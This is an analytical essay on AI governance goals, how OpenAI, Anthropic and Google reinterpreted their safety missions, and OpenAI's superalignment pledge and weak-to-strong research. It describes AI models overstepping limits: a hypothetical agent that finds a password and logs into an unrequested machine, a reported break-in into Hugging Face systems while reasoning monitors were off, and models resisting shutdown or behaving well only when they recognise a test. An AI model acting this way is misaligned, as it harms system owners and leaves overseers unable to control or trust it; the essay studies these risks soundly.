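After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct anything. Loss of control might give some warning, because developers can count how often their models resist shutdown or get around a restriction, but the count wouldn't show how close they were to losing control irreversibly. Existential security is no easier to check. Nobody can measure whether this century's risk is 10 percent or 1 percent, so two governments with opposite policies could both claim to be making progress.

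The Statement attracted people who agree on little else, as a minimal intent should, but most of them would give up nothing if it took effect. The companies and governments that would have to stop have not accepted it. Trump told the UN General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Entering "no" would still be too harsh, because a developer might accept a ban that also bound all its rivals.

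The Statement also openly takes a side on method. Some people fear extinction as much as its signatories do but think the best protection is for a careful developer to build superintelligence before a careless one does. Anyone who accepts the Statement has to give up that plan, at least until the conditions hold.

The meaning of "superintelligence" is already changing. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the US government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI, including spam filters. People drafting bans also define the term differently. The Future of Life Institute means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, whereas Sanders and Casar include systems that only match people "across a broad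 range of domains or tasks", which some current models arguably do.

The wording of a red line matters just as much. One of the campaign's examples would forbid systems capable of significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company that authorized its models to design their successors could argue it had not crossed this line, even if the models did nearly all the work. A list of red lines can also miss dangers its writers did not foresee.

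Rivals have partly accepted the idea of red lines. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed the call as individuals, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organization. But they signed a request for red lines and did not have to accept any specific one. The organizers report that the same six areas of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, came up independently at every workshop. The campaign convened the workshops, though, so the agreement may be less independent than it looks.

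Almost anyone would agree that others must not use AI to seize power. Persuading a government to follow that rule itself is harder, particularly if no election or court could remove it. Power can also concentrate without a coup, and less visibly. Guterres warned in Barbados that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and individuals. The rule also counts against a single centralized national AI project, which some strategists favor for safety reasons.

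Viatopia has a similar difficulty. A government that censors its critics could easily accept scientific knowledge and low catastrophic risk as goals, but not open debate about what society should value. MacAskill calls his list of goals provisional, and a shorter one might suit more governments.

American leadership works well as an intent for American officials, who can judge a policy on chips or data centers by whether it helps the country stay ahead. But the plan also assumes a way of achieving it, because it treats regulation mainly as an obstacle. Someone could want American leadership and think that stricter rules would serve it better. If a joint slowdown turned out to be the only safe course, the goal of American leadership would count against slowing down.

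### A model that exceeds its authority

Suppose a developer's best model carries out long tasks on customers' computer systems. In 98 of 100 trials, it does only what the tester authorized. In the other two, it finds a password and logs in to a machine that nobody asked it to use. At 10,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean about 200 intrusions daily. The developer can still switch the model off, and expects a fix to take three months. A rival plans to release a similar model in two weeks, and the developer doesn't know how that model behaves. The developer can release its own model now, give a few customers a version with fewer permissions, or wait for the fix.

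If the developer's intent is to benefit all humanity, it can defend any of these choices. Customers would gain from the model now, and the people whose machines it enters would lose.

The aim of avoiding extinction and loss of control makes the intrusions more important, and it favors waiting if managers consider only their own model. But they can argue that if they wait, customers will go to the rival, whose model may be worse, and that income from a release would pay for safety research. They cannot check either claim in two weeks, and they would profit from believing both.

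Existential security gives the managers a reason to report the problem to other developers and to governments, whatever they decide about the release. A shared record of such failures could help people make later models safer too, not just the one model that a fix protects. The rival might even check its own model and delay.

Someone who wanted to keep good futures open would ask which choices the developer could reverse. The developer can withdraw a restricted version that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For this goal, restricting or delaying the release is therefore better than releasing the weights openly, but the goal doesn't settle whether to restrict or delay.

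The Statement would apply to the release only if the model were superintelligent or the company meant to use it to build a superintelligent successor. The Sanders and Casar bill would cover the current model itself, because the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". If the rival were also American, it would face the same pause, so the developer would lose less by waiting.

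The model would probably cross none of the example red lines by logging in to an idle office computer, but it might cross the one on self-replication if it copied itself there without permission. The developer would then have to stop even if the rival went ahead. OpenAI has a rule of this kind, which the organizers of the red lines campaign quote. If a model passes a critical level of cyberattack capability, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to guess what competitors will do to follow this rule, but it judges for itself whether a model has passed the level.

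If the aim is to prevent a seizure of power, the developer should find out whether anyone trained the model to collect passwords and who could use them. If the behavior was accidental, this aim gives little further guidance.

For someone who wants American leadership, the answer depends on where the rival is based. A Chinese rival gives an American developer a reason to hurry. If the rival is also American, the country stays ahead either way, and a scandal over intrusions might put foreign customers off American AI. The Action Plan treats the decision of whether and how to release an open or closed model as "fundamentally up to the developer".

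The White House accord fits the facts most closely, because its signatories promised to keep their models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways. A developer that signed it should fix the fault and let its auditor and board committee check the fix. But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, and its four layers concern finding and fixing faults, so the company would still choose its own release date.

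### Whether a thin intent decides anything

The 2023 letter on extinction risk from AI lends support to an old objection that an intent minimal enough for everyone to accept doesn't determine what anyone should do. The company heads who signed the letter kept competing to build more capable models. They broke no promise by doing so, since each could believe the world was safer with his own company in the lead.

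Defenders of a minimal intent reply that rivals can agree on a prohibition without agreeing on what is good. When Segerie announced the red lines campaign, he said that even countries that still disagree about how to use AI need to settle "what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases like this, where people accept the same rule for different reasons. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s despite their deep disagreements.

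That treaty also shows how a prohibition can fail. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years after joining. The later treaty on chemical weapons has inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspection did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined, but other countries found out and could respond.

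The agreement between Trump and Xi suggests that AI rivals can accept a prohibition too. Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, insisted that it had nothing to do with the continuing competition between the two countries. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent spoke of a "major military operation", a term nobody has defined. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would meet the agreement's terms as Bessent described them.

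Prohibitions are also easiest to agree on when few people want the forbidden thing. Hardly any generals want a machine to launch nuclear weapons by itself. Autonomous battlefield weapons are more useful. The UN has discussed them since 2013, but Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* reports a recent setback in efforts to negotiate a treaty. A prohibition on superintelligence is even harder to agree on, because the companies that would have to give it up expect it to be worth more than anything else they could build. The reply therefore works best for a few narrow prohibitions whose violation outsiders can detect, and much less well for the Statement's ban.

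### Surviving into a poor future

Even an intent that prevented catastrophe might be too modest. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill calls work on making the future good a complement to preventing catastrophe. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives his comparison that raising the value of the future, if humanity survives, from 10 to 12.5 percent of what it could be would do as much good as removing all risk of not surviving.

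The comparison assumes an 80 percent chance of survival and a future worth 10 percent of the best possible if humanity survives, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 percent. Certain survival would raise this to 10 percent. Raising the future's value to 12.5 percent, with the chance of survival unchanged, would have the same effect. If the chance of survival were only 50 percent, the future's value would have to double to 20 percent to match the gain from certain survival. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think humanity will probably survive and will probably waste most of its opportunities.

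The ability to correct moral mistakes matters for a minimal intent because some arrangements could last. If one government or company used AI to make its own values permanent, humanity might be safe from extinction but never able to correct a mistake in those values. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe already covers part of this danger, since it includes a permanent dystopia, but it might not cover a dull, unfair but tolerable world.

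MacAskill concedes that people know far less about how to improve the long-run future than about how to reduce some risks, and he considers this the strongest argument against his view. Rivals would also find his goal harder to share than the goal of avoiding extinction. They can all see that extinction is bad, but they compete partly because each wants a different future.

Keeping options open is a less demanding intent, but it still rules out a permanent ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would prevent any good future that depends on superintelligence, even if scientists learned to build it safely and most people wanted it. The Statement's two conditions would allow development in that case, but nobody has settled who would decide whether they had been met, or whether one country's public could consent on behalf of other countries.

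## How AI developers have reinterpreted their missions

AI companies mostly judge for themselves whether they are serving their missions, which are often so broad that managers can defend very different policies under them. The managers also need money and fear that a rival will get ahead. If one reading of the mission would cost billions of dollars and another would not, and no outsider can overrule them, even honest managers have a strong reason to find the cheaper reading persuasive and so drift from the original mission.

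A company can change what its mission requires in three ways, and OpenAI has used all of them. A company can rewrite the mission, keep the wording but apply it differently (as UNEP did with the 1.5°C goal), or change who interprets it by appointing a new board or adopting a new legal structure.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

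The copy of this announcement now on OpenAI's website calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprinted the original text on the day it came out, and in that version the sentence ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from the website a day later. Someone has evidently edited the page since, although it still carries its 2015 date. The edit removed the limit that safety had placed on distribution, though it may have been meant only to smooth an awkward phrase.

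American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | Benefit humanity "as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
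| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world build it |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with a single sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, took the last change to OpenAI's mission statement as a sign that the company no longer put the same emphasis on safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported the change under a headline saying that OpenAI had "finally removed" the word "safely".

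The missing "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks. The word had described the benefits only since the 2022 return, although OpenAI had promised safe AI technology in earlier versions. OpenAI had also stated its mission in 2018 in nearly the same words as the new sentence. Its return for 2024 still includes the phrase "safely benefits humanity" further down, in the account of the year's work.

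The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" matters more. That phrase was in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 but not in the one for 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI finished a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares and would have made the old phrase hard to defend.

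### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter explained what its mission required. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race that left no time for safety, so it said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

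*Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this promise as one of the ways OpenAI had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI decides whether a rival has the right values, takes safety seriously and is close to success. The words "before we do" give it more discretion. Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and puts its own chance at 70 percent. The rival meets the typical trigger, yet OpenAI could argue that the promise doesn't apply because it is ahead, and it could keep competing for as long as it believed that.

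In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI and did not mention the promise. He came closest in expecting that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found the Charter still on OpenAI's website that September, with the promise intact, and asked the company to confirm that the promise still stood.

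Altman did promise to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Since he didn't address the old promise, readers can't tell whether he dropped it or merely left it out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that the fifth principle, adaptability, explicitly reserves the right to change course.

Altman defends adaptability with the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to release because it worried about the consequences. He now considers that worry misplaced, and says it led the company to release models step by step and learn from how people use them. This is a fair example of learning because the release tested the fear, but nothing comparable has tested the promise to stop competing.

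### Who interprets OpenAI's mission

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, explaining that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. It capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI did need the money, because nobody has built a frontier model on the budget the founders expected in 2015. But the company now had investors, and employees with shares, who would gain if the board interpreted the mission in a way that favored growth.

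The board failed the main test of its power in November 2023. The directors, whose legal duty was to the mission, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The mission's wording stayed the same, but it was now interpreted by different people, who knew that trying to remove Altman had ended with his return and most of those directors' departure.

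In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Taylor (2025), the board chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control and that both bodies kept the same mission. The restructuring removed the cap on returns, and in exchange the Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion. Taylor noted that this stake would grow as the company succeeded. The Foundation can therefore fund more good work, but it also loses money whenever it restrains the company.

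The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have opposed the restructuring. They agreed not to after nearly a year of talks. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from Delaware contain these conditions, among others:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
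- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including a halt to a model's release.
- The company must publish the Charter, and must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the company's mission.

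The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board.

Critics disagreed about how much this achieved. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported complaints that the deal had many gaps, and OpenAI did not answer the reporter's questions about how the Foundation would stay independent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the company's original plan.

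### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He first sued in early 2024 and moved the case to federal court that August. He accused Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping them. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

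Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when nine jurors unanimously found, after less than two hours of deliberation, that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports. The law allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cutoff dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and the jurors found that any harm to him occurred before those dates.

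Jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the verdict form required them to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary, stresses that the court did not endorse OpenAI's turn to commerce either. Musk said he would appeal and asked the court for an immediate final judgment on these claims so that he could. Months later, the court had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. His company xAI has gone to the appeals court in a separate case about trade secrets. Claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are still open, but the judge has expressed doubts about them and sent the parties to mediation.

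Musk was poorly placed to defend OpenAI's founding purpose, because he runs a competitor and OpenAI presented evidence that in 2018 he had agreed it would probably need a for-profit arm. But his case shows how hard it is to challenge gradual change in court. Musk testified that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it. A donor who sues at the first small step may not yet be able to show harm, and by the time the harm is plain, it may be too late to sue.

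### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

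OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous capability is widely available, withholding it from OpenAI's customers protects few people. The conditions are also stricter than they might have been, since they require a public announcement. But OpenAI would again judge whether it had met them. If every developer adopted the same clause, safeguards everywhere could sink to just above those of the least careful company, which would make a weakest-link problem worse.

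Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped a commitment to pause training if precautions fell behind capabilities. The policy, first published in 2023, had matched levels of capability with the precautions each would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

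Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organization, Anthropic's central argument is that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic would fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. It therefore turned some precautions, such as a demanding standard of protection against theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any precaution already in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

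This argument depends on how likely the main rival is to slow down if a developer pauses. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 4 percent if nobody pauses, 3 percent if it pauses and the rival slows down too, and 5 percent if it pauses and a less careful rival takes the lead. Pausing then lowers the risk only if the rival is more likely than not to slow down. A developer that puts that likelihood at 40 percent should keep going, since pausing would raise the risk to 4.2 percent, while one that puts it at 60 percent should pause, which would lower the risk to 3.8 percent. Outsiders can't check the estimate, and the developer earns more if it chooses the lower one.

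Anthropic's defenders and critics disagree about what it had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense by an Anthropic insider, argues that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. It concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on that defense cited an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay development "if needed" to have the precautions ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Readers of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post about trust, debated a remark that anyone who had believed even slightly in the policy would now feel betrayed.

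In 2023, Anthropic could still hope that its example would lead to matching pledges or regulation. By 2026, it knew that neither had come in the form it wanted. But anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might race ahead, which is when keeping a promise to pause requires sacrifice. If the promise gives way then, it binds only when it is easy to keep. Anthropic explained the change openly and kept its existing precautions, and both count in its favor. Still, critics who had relied on the pledge lost that assurance, even if its terms allowed the change.

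### Google's list of refusals

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said the list might change.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The new principles still refer to international law and human rights. Under them, Google is to supervise projects appropriately and weigh likely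 benefits against foreseeable risks.

Human Rights Watch objected that Google, an industry leader, had abandoned red lines it had set for itself. Margaret Mitchell, former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people.

Google's reason explains only part of what it removed. Someone who thinks democracies need strong defenses could well conclude that Google should help build them, and more people thought so after Russia invaded Ukraine than in 2018. But this does not explain why Google would need to be free to build surveillance systems that break international norms. An employee could also use the old list to object to a contract. Under the new principles, she would have to show that managers, who have more information than she does, had weighed the benefits and risks wrongly.

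### Telling learning from evasion

Outsiders can't see motives, but they can look for four signs that a change reflects learning. The company announces the change before it takes effect, ideally after saying what evidence would prompt it. It gives reasons that explain the whole change. Someone who doesn't gain from the change makes the decision, and people can still undo it if it proves mistaken. The entries below are judgments.

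| Change | Announced in advance | Reasons given | Decided by someone who does not gain | Reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2024 mission wording | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 restructuring | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Silence on the promise to stop competing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google's weapons and surveillance list | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

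OpenAI gave more advance notice of its retreat from openness than developers gave of most of these other changes. It predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, years before it stopped releasing details of its best models. OpenAI also benefited from the secrecy, so the prediction shows only that it did not come up with the safety and security rationale afterward.

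A company's stated reasons are the easiest sign to fake, because an honest company and a self-serving one can make the same argument about rivals. Reversibility is easy to overstate, since Anthropic could restore its pledge but could not undo the release of a model it would have withheld under the pledge. Who makes the decision is the most informative sign, and only the 2025 restructuring comes close to passing that test, because two attorneys general could object to it.

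Another test is whether a company ever changes its rules in ways that cost it money. A company that follows the evidence should sometimes tighten its rules, and if every revision over ten years relaxes something, chance is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI did slow some of its training in August 2026 after a serious security incident.

### What could hold a meaning steady

Fiduciary duties, which oblige directors to put a purpose or another party ahead of themselves, have a mixed record. OpenAI's directors had such a duty in 2023 and lost when they acted on their understanding of it. The present safety committee has done better in smaller matters. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a model delay, without pushback, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. But as of September 2026, he was the only director on the Foundation's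 board who was not also on the company's, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had staff to help with oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives people with no stake in the company the power to choose a majority of its directors. The company consults the trust on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it adopted version 3.0. The trustees may have found the reasons for the changes convincing, or consultation may have given them too little power to object.

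Regulators can hold a company to its published commitments, but this may lead it to promise less. California's SB 53 exposes large developers to penalties if they break their own published safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law and with European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is narrower than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. OpenAI's strongest promises therefore remain in the Preparedness Framework, which has weaker legal backing.

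Outside checks are limited by what the checker can see. Not For Private Gain examined 20 commitments to the attorneys general and rated five as kept and eight as "presumed" kept, usually because nothing public suggested otherwise. It had doubts about five, including the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and found two not yet due. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation involved in June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company's monitors of its models' reasoning were not running on that evaluation. The public cannot tell whether the safety committee knew about these earlier problems.

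An auditor with full access could find that out. But auditors compare a company's actions with its rules at the time, so Anthropic could pass even a perfect audit under version 3.0 for a decision the earlier policy would have forbidden. To catch such a change, the auditor would also need to report on the old rule, or someone outside the company would need a say in replacing it.

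## Deadlines for alignment research and the superalignment pledge

A company can make a purpose harder to reinterpret by attaching a date to it, because everybody notices when the date has passed. A deadline also forces researchers to make choices, since a team with four years has to drop ideas that would take ten. But a deadline achieves little unless someone can tell whether the work is finished. Otherwise, the team can declare success whenever it likes. The team also needs resources that managers can't take back when a more profitable use turns up, and someone has to answer for failure.

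### Kennedy's finish line

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to Earth" before the end of the decade, as NASA's *Excerpt from the 'Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs'* records. He did not specify how to get there. Engineers argued for another year about whether to fly straight to the surface or send a small lander down from lunar orbit, and they chose the lander. The requirement to return the astronaut safely ruled out a one-way trip, which would have been the cheapest shortcut.

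In a passage that the blogger beamjockey (2011) reproduces, Kennedy warned Congress that the goal would take "scientific and technical manpower, materiel and facilities", possibly at the expense of other important work. NASA considers only the Panama Canal and the Manhattan Project comparable in scope to Apollo. Congress voted the money year by year and could question NASA's managers in public, as it did after a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, and he and his crew were back on Earth four days later, five months before the deadline.

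The moon landing was an easy finish line to recognize because it was a physical event that even a hostile observer could check, and the Soviet Union would gladly have exposed a fake. Kennedy chose it as a substitute for his larger purpose of winning a worldwide battle "between freedom and tyranny", which has no such moment of completion.

Nobody has found a good substitute for alignment. A developer wants to know that a system will behave well everywhere, including where it could do enormous harm, but cannot safely test it there. The system may behave well in a test because it has recognized the test. Since superintelligence doesn't exist yet, researchers have to experiment on weaker systems and judge how far the results carry over.

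### Four years and a fifth of the compute

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) gave a new team four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They conceded that OpenAI had no way to control a superintelligent system, because its existing methods relied on people judging what a model did, and people would not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves.

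The plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work and align stronger systems step by step. This helps only if the first automated researcher is trustworthy. The team therefore wanted to develop a training method for tasks that people cannot grade, partly by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. It would then search for problems in the trained model's behavior and internals. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them.

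A footnote required the team to produce "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community" before the work would count as complete. That is better than leaving the verdict to OpenAI, but the footnote did not identify the people who had to be convinced, and experts can agree on something false. OpenAI hoped that if the team failed, its findings would help everyone "plan appropriately".

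OpenAI promised its superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured by July 2023, as South China Morning Post also reported, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If a company's compute tripled every year, a fifth of the original stock would be less than 7 percent of the total after one year and 0.7 percent after three.

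### Weak teachers and strong students

The team's best-known result appeared that December. There were no superhuman models to practice on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see the best it could do. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

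PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the student 75 percent, and the copy trained on correct answers 90 percent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2. A student can outdo its teacher this way because it may already have learned the task in earlier training, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80 percent.

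The results were poor in reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Of the tasks tested, this was the closest to alignment, because companies use reward models to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues also thought their setup might be too easy. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, but a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It will also have had plenty of practice imitating people, so it may copy its supervisors' errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

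Later theory points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors that depend heavily on the supervisor's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. A student that trains too long on weak labels starts to learn their mistakes. This is discouraging for the original problem, since people would still have to be fairly good judges of superhuman work.

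### The team's end

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. The company told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team after ten months and giving them other work.

Days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team had never received the promised compute. Half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work told him that it got far less than 20 percent through the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that the leadership routinely rejected its requests for more. One of them said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it in the last year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have refused nearly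 every request for three years without breaking its promise.

Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares, and outsiders cannot check what they told him. But Leike made part of the complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence in the company, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

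OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized rigorous testing of models in development. The passages Kahn quotes don't mention the 20 percent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly researchers find other uses for compute that nobody has reserved. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, for security reasons. Within a week, compute for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers expanded the same kind of work on other models enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. A safety team with a claim on a quarterly compute budget has to compete with colleagues who use free compute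 this quickly.

The four-year deadline falls in July 2027. Both people who set it have left OpenAI, so it is hard to say who there would be accountable for missing it.

### Later dates

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 2027 deadline for interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. Anthropic wanted to reach the point by then where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a sophisticated "MRI for AI" that could diagnose even very advanced systems.

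OpenAI announced its next deadlines on a livestream that October. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, set out two goals: an AI system that works at the level of a research intern, and a full AI researcher. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) and The Information both reported these goals. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the second as the company's "North Star" for the next few years.

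| Goal | Set | Due | Mainly about | Who decides if it is met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Safety | Researchers in the field |
| Interpretability that detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Safety | Not stated |
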